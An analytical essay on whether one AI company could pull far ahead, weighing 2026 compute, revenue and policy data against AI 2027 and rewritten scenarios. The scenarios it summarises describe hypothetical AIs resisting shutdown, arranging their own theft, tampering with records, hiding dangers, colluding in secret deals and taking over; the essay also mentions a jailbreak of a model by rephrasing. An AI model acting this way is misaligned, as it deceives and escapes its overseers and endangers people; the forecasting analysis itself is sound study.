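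The critic is right that many readers will take OpenBrain for OpenAI, but a suspicion about motives can't show that small leads stay small. It also has to compete with a duller explanation. Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI was probably ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and that they assumed the situation would continue. By the time they were close to publishing, the race looked tighter, but a change that large would have affected the whole scenario, so they left it as it was. (A company in search of investors might also have preferred a story in which its product doesn't kill almost everyone.)

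Lifland now thinks a close race is definitely more likely than he did then. He also thinks the team could have foreseen this. OpenAI had been ahead mostly because it was the first to use much more compute than the others, and that advantage was bound to shrink if compute didn't stay concentrated in one company.

### What automation has done to the companies so far

According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

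By contrast, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains. The News International covered the interview on 29 November.

The two statements are compatible. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could be contributing a lot while only keeping progress at its old pace. In that case DeepMind would have a multiplier above 1 and still see a steady line on its index. Things may also have changed in the weeks between the statements. But the October report included measurements, while Kavukcuoglu gave an executive's impression of a product his company sells, so the report deserves more weight.

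Neither statement compares DeepMind with its rivals, so neither can show whether automation is widening the gap between the companies. Epoch AI's index allows a rough comparison of released models. At the end of 2025, the best model was two points ahead of the best model from any other company. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1, also by two points, and by late November the top two were roughly tied. The leader's typical margin in months hasn't grown either.

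There are some signs of a gap opening below the top two companies. Google last set a record on the index in November 2025, and over the following seven months only OpenAI and Anthropic set new ones. We would expect this if those two companies had begun to get more out of automated research. But Google was also losing senior researchers to both of them, and the index can't distinguish between these explanations.

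The test is also too weak to rule out the small effects that AI 2027 predicts for this stage, when the multiplier is only 1.5 in early 2026 and about 2 by the end of the year. Since algorithms are half of progress, a multiplier of 2 would make overall progress 1.5 times as fast, so a lead of the same length in time would be worth three points instead of two. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain by at least that difference. With a multiplier of 10, the same lead would be worth about 11 points, which would be obvious if the leader released its best model.

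In AI 2027, OpenBrain's research multiplier rises from 3 to 10 during the months when it keeps its best models to itself. If a real leader also withheld its best models, the index would not show whether its lead had grown.

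## Whether compute, money or government could leave one company in front

Figures on compute, revenue and investment are another way to see whether one company is pulling away, because a leading company can hide its best models more easily than its datacentres or what it pays for them. These resources also matter in their own right, because a company with far more chips than anyone else could run more experiments and more AI researchers, even if a rival had the better model when automation began.

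In AI 2027, OpenBrain gets 20% of the world's AI compute through the market. In the slowdown ending, it gets another 30% through the President's order.

### Who uses the chips

Compute is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute, owned or rented, five large American developers were using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total in operation at roughly 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents, depending on how long new chips take to install. Dividing each developer's compute by the world total gives its rough share. The last column shows the AI Futures Project's forecast, which assumes for illustration that OpenAI leads in 2027.

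| Developer | Compute used, Dec 2025 (millions) | 90% range | Share of world total | AI 2027's forecast for Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11–15% | 20% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10–13% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7–10% | 11% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6–8% | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4–5% | 9% or 12% |

(The forecast has xAI using only its own chips, which are 9% of the total, but then gives its usage as 12%.)

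AI 2027's forecast of the leading company's compute has been mostly accurate, except for the size of the lead. It expected the leader to have about 1.6 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025, or about 9% of a total of 18 million, and OpenAI had about 1.7 million. The forecast also gave the leader 25% more compute than the next company. OpenAI led by only about 10%, and the ranges of the estimates overlap so much that Google DeepMind may have been ahead.

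OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both rates held until the end of 2027, OpenAI would have 19–26% of the world's compute, which is about the share OpenBrain has in AI 2027. But Anthropic would have 13–18% if its compute also grew fourfold a year, and it has probably been growing faster than OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If compute followed spending, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI in about spring 2027, when OpenBrain is pulling ahead of its rivals in the scenario.

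These companies can still add chips without taking them from one another, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other uses, such as social media recommendation systems and smaller developers' models. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute between them, grow a third faster than the world total, and have about 80% within five years. Once the leading companies had taken over most of that other compute, one company's growth would limit the others' much more, but on these numbers that would happen after 2027.

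How a company divides its compute may matter more than how much it has. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. The AI Futures Project has its leading company cut that share from 28% in 2026 to 13% in late 2027, while the share for research experiments rises from 6% to 35%. A rival with the same number of chips that kept the 2026 division would have about a sixth as much compute for experiments. Changing the division looks like the easiest way for one American company to get a big advantage in research compute. But the company would have to turn customers away, and they would take their money to a rival, which could spend it on more chips.

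### Who has the money

The AI Futures Project expected the leading company's revenue to reach an annual rate of $50 billion by the end of 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reached that rate. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). A month later, the Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's at about $50 billion. Much of the difference arises because Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners in full. Counted the same way, OpenAI's revenue was about $70 billion, the figure Parekh (2026), in *AI*, used to compare the two.

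OpenAI and Anthropic have also changed places quickly. At the end of 2025 OpenAI was earning more than twice as much as Anthropic. By August 2026 Anthropic was ahead, with $65 billion against just over $40 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Anthropic's growth then slowed. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's filing for its stock-market listing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI in the third quarter.

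Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is short of capital. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz. Parekh values both companies at around $1.2 trillion, and puts their commitments to buy compute at $895 billion for Anthropic and $750 billion for OpenAI. Those commitments are a burden as well as an advantage. Anthropic expects to incur about $450 billion of its purchase and lease commitments by the end of 2030, which is over $100 billion a year and more than it earns now.

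Some of their competitors can spend heavily on AI before earning anything from it. The largest cloud companies' AI investment was on course to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). When Anthropic filed to go public in June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX. The article said the lead could be fleeting, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own build-out.

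More money might not help much either. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on a leading company's growth. Even record spending isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, so a company with an extra $100 billion would still have to wait for chips, though it could outbid some competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic are growing faster than the rest of the industry, but neither is pulling far ahead of the other.

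### The companies that own the chips

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* describes OpenAI as renting mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. OpenAI has since signed contracts with Google and Amazon as well.

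Google and Amazon are also large investors in Anthropic. After its listing, Amazon would own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares would generally carry no votes, while a company owned by the founders would hold 50.1% of the voting power.

These ties mostly spread the advantage among several AI developers. A cloud company that earns money from two of them has little reason to deny either one computing power. Ending these ties would also be expensive for both sides. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud by 2036, and that cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026.

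But the ties also leave a lot of power with the owners, especially Google. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and DeepMind probably used less than half of that. The AI Futures Project expects Google to devote 90% of its compute to advanced AI by the end of 2027. If Google did so and kept its quarter of the total, DeepMind would have over 22%, more than OpenBrain. Google would have to give up cloud customers, including Anthropic, which it partly owns (about a seventh), but no other company could get so far ahead in chips just by choosing to.

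Companies can also rent chips to competitors without being ordered to. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 datacentre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone was about half of what xAI had been using. The deal resembles a small version of AI 2027's merger, and it roughly fits Lifland's suggestion that a leader might buy chips from companies with worse AIs. But Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI in compute, so the deal made the top companies more evenly matched. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google, but it hasn't stopped competing, since it plans to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

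### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to raise production for the Korean War. It lets the President make companies put national defence orders ahead of other work, offer loans and other incentives for producing critical goods, and set up voluntary agreements with industry, as Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* explains. The text of the Act also gives the President a broadly worded power to allocate materials, services and facilities.

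AI 2027's merger needs the Act to move the rivals' compute, end their research and transfer many of their staff.

The government has the best legal basis for moving rented compute. If the Pentagon gave OpenBrain a priority contract, the priority could pass down to OpenBrain's suppliers, and a cloud company might then have to serve OpenBrain before a customer like Anthropic. The government wouldn't have to take anything that Anthropic owned. Taking datacentres from Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own theirs, would be much harder. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. The Supreme Court had ruled in *Youngstown v. Sawyer* (1952) that President Truman couldn't seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Government lawyers would presumably fall back on the allocation power and argue that it covers datacentres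 as it does any other facility.

Nothing in the Act plainly lets a President forbid a line of research. An order could make the research impossible by taking away the chips, but it would depend entirely on the allocation power. The Act's priority power excludes employment contracts, so a President couldn't use it to assign a Google researcher to OpenBrain.

The AI Futures Project concedes much of this in a footnote. The merger works politically and legally because the rivals' leaders cooperate by not suing and by accepting token payments for their compute. At the group's own forecast of $15,000 per H100-equivalent in 2027, the chips that change hands would cost about $360 billion, more than twice OpenBrain's $140 billion revenue for that year. In effect, the ending relies on the voluntary part of the Act, which can shield cooperating companies from antitrust claims, and hardly at all on the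 Act's power to compel them.

Antitrust enforcement might not be much of an obstacle. Fortune (2025) reports legal scholar Singh's view that the Trump administration has enforced competition law leniently to support American AI companies as "national champions" against China. However, Singh was writing about companies that cooperate on building datacentres, and a government can be lenient with several companies without favouring one of them.

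### Whether the rivals would agree

Gatlen thinks the enormous political weight of Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would probably stop a President from favouring one company or combining the companies' teams and compute. AI 2027 offers some support for this view, since earlier in the story advisers from the technology industry tell the President that nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he holds off.

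AI 2027 suggests that the chief executives could be "brought in and thereby bought off". They join a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President, which has to approve any change to the rules that the AIs follow. An executive who believed that someone else was months away from building superintelligence might well prefer a seat on that committee to running a company about to become irrelevant.

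This answer is better than it first appears, because only a few people would have to agree. Anthropic's founders will have a majority of its votes, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, and Musk controls SpaceX. But other shareholders could sue if datacentres were sold for token sums, and a seat on a committee would not benefit them. Amazon and Google would together own 28% of Anthropic, so they would have a strong interest in what happened to it, whether or not they had votes.

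The bargain also depends on how far behind the rivals are. An executive whose company is nine months behind in the middle of takeoff may well take the seat. One whose company is a month behind could still hope to win, and would want to know why OpenBrain should absorb the others and not the reverse. Gatlen's objection therefore gets stronger as the race gets closer. The government could still arrange a merger of equals, or two followers could join forces, as they do in a later rewriting of the scenario, but neither would give us OpenBrain. (China has less to negotiate in AI 2027, where almost all of its compute is already working for DeepCent.)

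Scott Alexander doesn't expect full nationalisation. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote that the team expected AI companies to end up in the same category as uranium miners. Governments watch uranium miners closely, but they can watch five companies that closely as easily as one.

### What the government did in 2026

In January 2026, a Pentagon memorandum directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" of the models. Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act unless the company gave way by that Friday. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, thought the legality of using the Act depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the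 Act's ambiguities could help either side. Bloomberg's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026) described the Pentagon's planned steps as unprecedented and likely to risk a massive legal fight.

Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the threat by Friday. Hegseth instead designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to move away from its models. Anthropic promised to challenge any such designation in court.

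An American government has shown that it will threaten a leading AI company with the Act over much less than superintelligence, which supports AI 2027 a little. But Hegseth wanted Anthropic's product on different terms. He didn't threaten to move its chips or close down its research. The threat also ended before a court could rule on it, so we know no more than before about what the Act permits. The government backed away from using the Act on one company, then worth $380 billion. That may mean it would never use the Act on five, but the administration may instead have preferred a harsher punishment.

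Later events fit AI 2027 less well. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem* that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and that it announced it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider". A customer that wants several suppliers has a reason to keep several companies in business.

That same month the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models offline three days after releasing Fable. Media reports traced the order to Amazon. Its researchers had got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones. Amazon may have been sincerely alarmed, but it also sells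 competing models, and its stake in Anthropic evidently didn't keep it from reporting the finding.

Anthropic was releasing new Fable models again by September, so the order did no lasting damage to its position. But it gives a reason to doubt that a government would protect the leader. In AI 2027, the rivals' lobbying against OpenBrain fails. In June 2026, a company with a rival product complained to the White House, and within days the best released model in the world was offline. Government action could shorten a lead at least as easily as lengthen it, because a single order can hold a company back, whereas giving it five competitors' chips would take their consent or years in court.

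Officials had also reportedly discussed buying government stakes in several major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had raised the idea of giving the government shares in OpenAI. Such stakes would give the government some influence over each company without merging them.

On 29 September, President Trump and the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

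Each company signed for itself. Five of the six develop leading models (Nvidia mainly sells the chips), and they include all three that Gatlen considers too powerful to absorb. So in late 2026 the White House is dealing with a group of companies and hasn't picked a favourite. But the accord is voluntary, which makes it weak evidence of what a President would do in an emergency. AI 2027's President also leaves the companies separate until November 2027, when DeepCent is about to catch up. Common standards might even make a later merger easier, because in the story OpenBrain can't use some American compute that is too hard to secure.

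The motive for a merger is weaker than in AI 2027, at least for now. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. In the story, China has about twice that share and a stolen model.

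## Scenarios rewritten with several leading companies

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant of AI 2027 with a closer race. Steven Veld wrote it during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and Kokotajlo and Lifland helped choose the events. OpenBrain's two American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, begin 2027 one month behind. OpenBrain's lead comes from Agent-2, an internal model that it is using for research but hasn't released.

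Veld also has Agent-4 resist being shut down. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, Agent-4 lets OpenBrain shut it down, which Kokotajlo now calls a flaw. Veld's smaller changes make alignment slightly easier, the American government's reaction more competent, and AIs' ability to persuade people more important. He kept the dates the same. Any of these changes could affect the ending, so comparing the two stories doesn't isolate the effect of competition. But we can still ask which change produced each turn in the plot.

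### Three companies go to market

Among American companies in early 2027, Elaris sells the most reliable personal assistant, NeuroMorph leads on coding benchmarks, and OpenBrain has the best automated researcher. In May and June their executives argue about whether to release stronger models. Some want more time to fix faults and would rather use the computing power for research. Others say that the first company to market gets the revenue and investment it needs to keep building datacentres. They win the argument, and the companies release agents that can do a large share of software engineering and other remote work. Unemployment jumps.

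This follows directly from the closer race, though it changes the dates very little. In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, so Veld's public gets roughly comparable AI only a month or two sooner. A bigger difference is that three companies now sell such models, each with its own faults.

One of those faults kills four intensive-care patients. A hospital network has NeuroMorph's Neuro-2 update the software that controls its medication dispensers, and Neuro-2 removes a rarely triggered safety check to make the code faster. NeuroMorph's researchers find that the AI knew an overdose was possible and didn't tell the engineers. NeuroMorph withdraws the model. Congress requires the companies to give the Department of Energy their best models for security testing, and authorises $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI.

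Neuro-2 was on sale because of competition, but it was dangerous because its training had rewarded speed, and a lone leader's model could easily have the same fault. Veld's more competent government explains the political response at least as much as competition does.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog doubted that there would be much response. The reader guessed that it would take about 10,000 deaths to provoke one, and expected the public to demand a halt to AI rather than better alignment. Veld granted that this was quite likely, but pointed out that the President, not Congress, takes the most drastic measures in his story. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 within days of its release over a much smaller problem, which gives him some support.

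The reader's objection matters because Veld thinks early release is one of the main benefits of a close race. He expects people who have seen powerful AI for themselves to demand more scrutiny of the companies. If they are indifferent instead, companies in the race still put unreliable models into hospitals, with little benefit to society.

### Different choices about safety

The companies also disagree about how their AIs should reason. OpenBrain is the first to let its model reason partly in internal signals instead of words, and NeuroMorph quickly does the same. Elaris tries the method but finds that it makes misbehaviour harder to catch. Its customers value reliability, so it keeps to reasoning that people can read.

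After the hospital deaths, NeuroMorph raises the share of its compute used for safety from 4% to 9%, compared with 7% at Elaris and 3% at OpenBrain. NeuroMorph has particular success with probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. Elaris then uses NeuroMorph's research to train Elara-3, which no longer reasons only in words but doesn't show the misbehavior seen in Elaris's earlier experiments.

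Having more companies raises the chance that at least one will build a trustworthy AI, but also that at least one will build a dangerous one. Veld isn't sure which effect is stronger. Elara-3 turns out well partly because he made alignment easier in his scenario, and he says he is more optimistic about alignment than most of the AI Futures Project. One reader doubted that Elara-3 would be so well aligned.

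Another reader wanted Veld to name real companies, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have behaved differently and it could matter which comes second or third. This is a good objection to the argument from variety, because an author who invents the companies can choose which one is careful.

A close race could also make every company spend less on safety, the effect that formal models of racing concentrate on. Veld gives it little weight because OpenBrain already spends only 3% on alignment in AI 2027 and so has little left to cut. But that reasoning applies only to OpenBrain. The two trailing companies in his scenario spend two to three times as large a share on alignment as the leader does. If they had cut their spending to OpenBrain's level, Elara-3 might not have existed.

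Their caution slows them down. By August OpenBrain's lead is growing, and Elaris is falling behind despite having more compute, because reasoning in text is less efficient. Veld doesn't say how many months the lead has reached. So the race stays close for only about half a year, even in a story written to explore a close race.

### The followers merge, and the AIs test each other

As in AI 2027, OpenBrain builds Agent-4 in September, and it is misaligned. OpenBrain's researchers become suspicious and circulate a memo. Agent-4 expects them to shut it down, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's AI, Deep-1, is also misaligned. The two AIs secretly join forces, and Agent-4 helps Deep-1 become far more capable.

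All of this happens because Agent-4 resists, and none of it depends on how many American companies there are. A reader asked why Agent-4, which is more intelligent than Deep-1, doesn't take over their joint system. Veld replied that DeepCent's staff still decide which models run, and that they trust Deep-1 more than an American AI. Deep-1 takes the risk because it expects to lose to an American model otherwise. Veld conceded that a slower, more cautious merger of the two AIs would have been more rational.

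The merger of the two American followers, by contrast, depends on the closer race. Together they can still hope to overtake OpenBrain, which two companies nine months behind would have little hope of doing. Their chief executives have been privately discussing a merger since the summer. On 10 October a whistleblower leaks the memo about Agent-4 to the *New York Times*, and Elaris takes over NeuroMorph, whose shareholders get 40% of the combined company. The companies merge without a government order.

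The President then orders Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment, under the Department of Energy's supervision. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has tampered with its own records, and it draws attention to anything suspicious in Elara-3's behaviour, so the human experts find the results ambiguous. The White House decides that Agent-4 is more likely than not misaligned and has it shut down. Elara-3 keeps running under strict controls.

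This is the clearest benefit of competition in the story. A government can have two AIs examine each other only if the two are roughly comparable. A second AI also makes it easier to give up the first. In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain has no comparable AI to turn to, so it goes back to its older, weaker models and gives up much of its lead.

It is less clear that the two AIs would be comparable. If AI 2027's progress multipliers still apply, a one-month lead at the end of October 2027 equals about 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, and OpenBrain's lead has grown since January. Veld argues that Elara-3 has an advantage because it is telling the truth, and a false story always contains inconsistencies somewhere. That might not be enough against an opponent with the equivalent of four more years of ordinary research.

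### The President backs the follower

By November DeepCent has overtaken the United States for the first time, thanks to Agent-4. The President wants to pool American compute and has to decide which of OpenBrain and Elaris should absorb the other. He chooses Elaris to lead, and uses the Defense Production Act to sell it most of OpenBrain's compute. Elaris now has more than 300,000 automated researchers working on Elara-3 and devotes 20% of its compute to alignment and control. A committee of officials and company leaders takes charge of decisions that affect national security.

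The President has a choice only because the race was close. His choice depends on Veld's other changes. Elara-3 looks trustworthy in a world where alignment is easier, and Agent-4 caused the emergency by arranging its own theft. The forced sale also raises harder versions of the legal problems with AI 2027's merger. In AI 2027, the losing companies' leaders agree to the merger and don't sue, but Veld never says that OpenBrain agrees to the sale.

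The United States therefore goes from three leading companies in January to two in October and one in November. Veld drops AI 2027's assumption of a long lead but keeps its assumption that one company ends up with the others' resources. The main rivals for the rest of the story are three AIs and the countries that run them.

### The escape and the deal

Agent-4 escapes from DeepCent's datacentres and makes itself available for anyone to download. It tells dozens of governments that the United States shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, India and Brazil, start using it. The United States threatens them with sanctions. It also offers 15% of its AI compute to countries that let American inspectors into their datacentres, and gives close allies a limited vote on its committee. On 4 December Iranian drones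 hit an Elaris datacentre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further American progress could justify a nuclear response.

Nearly all of this comes from Agent-4's resistance and persuasiveness, not from the closer race in January. One reader thought the worst omission was a war over chips, because a country that was losing might destroy the factories that make them. Veld replied that sabotage, by an earlier draft's estimate, would slow AI progress by about 10%, mostly through cyberattacks, which would provoke less backlash than bombing. The reader thought 10% was too low.

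Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, now called Deep-2, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over the world, and the United States has narrowly regained its lead. The two AIs therefore offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone and the three AIs divide the rest of the universe. Deep-2 would get 50%, Agent-4 would get 25%, and Elara-3 would manage the other 25% on behalf of the United States and its allies. Elara-3 informs the White House, which accepts. Other governments hear only about an arms-control treaty. To enforce it, they shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months while the AIs prepare a joint successor, Consensus-1, which will uphold both the treaty and the secret deal. Humanity prospers but permanently loses three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth.

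Leaving aside whether rival AIs would generally bargain like this, readers found two weak points in the deal:

- **Proving the threat.** Agent-4 and Deep-2 have to reveal their weapons to make Elara-3 take them seriously, although they have been hiding them. Veld answered that they plan to attack at once if the talks fail, so a warning costs them little.
- **Getting other countries to sign.** They should wonder why the United States is giving up its advantage. Veld thought they would sign anyway, because they have few alternatives and three superhumanly persuasive AIs are all urging them to.

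The second answer relies on Veld's assumption about persuasion, and competition between companies has nothing to do with it.

Veld was surprised by how closely his ending resembled AI 2027's slowdown ending. He had tried two other endings and run into problems with both, and he can't tell whether the resemblance reflects something about the world or his own lack of imagination. He thinks the deal could plausibly collapse into a world war, and he chose a version where it holds largely because that was easier to work out. Kokotajlo found the rapid upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he said similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. The fairly happy ending is therefore poor evidence that several companies are safer than one.

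### The two missing stories

Veld's scenario differs from the slowdown ending in both of its main variables, so two combinations remain unwritten.

| | Agent-4 accepts shutdown | Agent-4 resists |
|---|---|---|
| **OpenBrain starts 3–9 months ahead** | AI 2027's slowdown ending | Unwritten |
| **OpenBrain starts one month ahead** | Unwritten | Veld's scenario |

We can guess at one of the missing stories, in which the race is close and Agent-4 accepts its shutdown. DeepCent never gets a copy of Agent-4, so it probably doesn't overtake the United States. Elaris continues with Elara-3, and the President has no emergency to justify forcing the companies to merge. The United States would lose less time than in AI 2027's slowdown ending and might keep two leading companies.

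If OpenBrain is far ahead and Agent-4 resists, the outcome looks worse than in Veld's version. The government has no comparable AI that could test or replace Agent-4. DeepCent still gets its copy, and the United States has to start again from a much weaker system.

In both guesses, the closer race turns out better, but only if the second company's AI is trustworthy. If Elara-3 had turned out like Agent-4, the President would have been choosing between two misaligned AIs.

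A more general doubt applies to any story this detailed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that supporters of such scenarios value them because critics have to say which step they find implausible, while sceptics reply that plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. For example, if each of ten turns in Veld's plot had an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story would have about an 11% chance of happening. The story is still worth considering, but its separate turns deserve more attention than its ending.

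### Scenarios that separate speed from concentration

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, presents five scenarios arranged by how fast AI progresses and how concentrated its development is. AI 2027 combines a fast takeoff with a single American leader, so it can't show which of the two causes the dangers it describes. Treating speed and concentration separately also allows for slow progress under a few powerful companies, or fast progress with many developers.

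The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. These conditions allow 512 combinations. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten stories. They deliberately gave no probabilities.

The table summarises the five scenarios, each with two endings. The second column gives the initial yearly growth the researchers assumed for the compute in the largest training run.

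| Scenario | Growth in training compute | Who is at the front | Endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | 2.5× | FrontierAI, an American company, with capable open-weight rivals | AI becomes a useful everyday tool; or criminals misuse open models |
| Big AI | 3× | Three American companies level, two more close behind | An economy run with AI agents; or companies that governments can't control |
| Diplomacy | 3.25× | FrontierAI and two American rivals | A global licensing system; or a pause that breaks down |
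| Arms race | 3.25× | Three American companies in a state project, against a Chinese consortium | War over Taiwan; or a standoff between blocs |
| Take-off | 3.5× | FrontierAI and China's UnboundAI, ahead of their domestic rivals | Abundance under AI management; or an AI takeover |

The scenarios separate the two variables less cleanly than the design suggests. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* defines centralised development as having a single dominant actor. Yet Big AI, its story about concentrated corporate power, has three companies nearly tied, a closer race than Veld's. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't define the two scales precisely.

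No two scenarios differ only in concentration. Plateau and Big AI come closest, since progress is fairly gradual in both, but they also differ in whether investment dries up and whether governments restrict open models. The scenarios therefore can't isolate the effects of concentration, though they do show that speed and concentration needn't go together.

One of the nine conditions is whether there is a "clear front-runner", which the researchers define as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. They thought such a lead could give a company more time for alignment and make it easier for governments to intervene. By this definition, neither AI 2027, where OpenBrain leads by 3–9 months, nor Veld's scenario has a clear front-runner, so the Centre's design can't distinguish a nine-month lead from a one-month lead.

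The endings differ in who causes the harm. In Plateau's darker ending, FrontierAI makes a breakthrough and its rivals hire its researchers. A company that publishes its models' weights catches up in four months, and outsiders soon remove the safeguards. A wave of automated hacking follows, although no AI tries to seize power. Big AI's darker ending has little of this, because the leading companies have shut out open models. There, the companies cause the harm by informally agreeing not to compete and threatening to withdraw their services from Europe.

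Take-off discusses AI 2027 more than the other scenarios do. Its story is similar for a while, since FrontierAI keeps its best model for its own research and pulls ahead of its American rivals. Later the President, worried about how much power the company has, asks it to release the model. The chief executive resists until the model itself persuades him. UnboundAI responds two months later with its own models, some of them open-weight, and by the end of 2029 less advanced companies also have superintelligent AIs.

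Both of Take-off's endings start with this same large group of developers. In one, the AIs mostly serve human welfare. In the other, most of them have been misaligned all along, each with different goals. Their conflicting goals delay a takeover but don't prevent it. After months of secret negotiation, the AIs build a joint successor, Descendent, which takes over the world and confines people to safe zones. Since both endings have the same number of developers, the outcome depends on whether alignment worked.

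Descendent is very similar to Consensus-1, but the two weren't developed independently. Kokotajlo and Lifland advised the Centre on its scenarios, and Juijn gave Veld feedback on his.

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) also has separate scales for AI's capability and for how widely its development and use are spread. But only one of its five scenarios, Take-Off, has fast progress, and it scores low for distribution, so none of the scenarios combines fast progress with many developers. The office expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI until 2030, and developers in Take-Off neglect safety because they are racing, so an industry can be highly concentrated without having a single leader like OpenBrain.

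## Whether a close race leaves time for safety work

In AI 2027's slowdown ending, OpenBrain gives up lead time to work on safety. After the vote in October 2027, it restricts Agent-4 and brings in several dozen outside researchers, which quintuples its expertise in alignment. The researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 from different weeks and catch them telling contradictory lies. Agent-4 was hiding research it meant to use to align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down and trains Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read.

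In the AI Futures Project's timeline, OpenBrain has the evidence and Safer-1 by November. But Safer-1 is still misaligned, and OpenBrain can use it only because researchers can see what it is planning. OpenBrain takes until January 2028 to build Safer-2, which is aligned and about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. The safety work takes about three months, and DeepCent was only two months behind when that work began. OpenBrain can take that long because it gets its American rivals' chips.

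Suppose one of those rivals is a month behind and keeps its chips. At the end of October, OpenBrain's one-month lead equals about 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. If OpenBrain then progresses at 20 times the ordinary rate with Safer-1 while the rival progresses at 50 to 70 times, the rival makes up 30 to 50 of those months each calendar month. It catches up in four to seven weeks, well before Safer-2 is ready. The AI it has by then is probably much like Agent-4.

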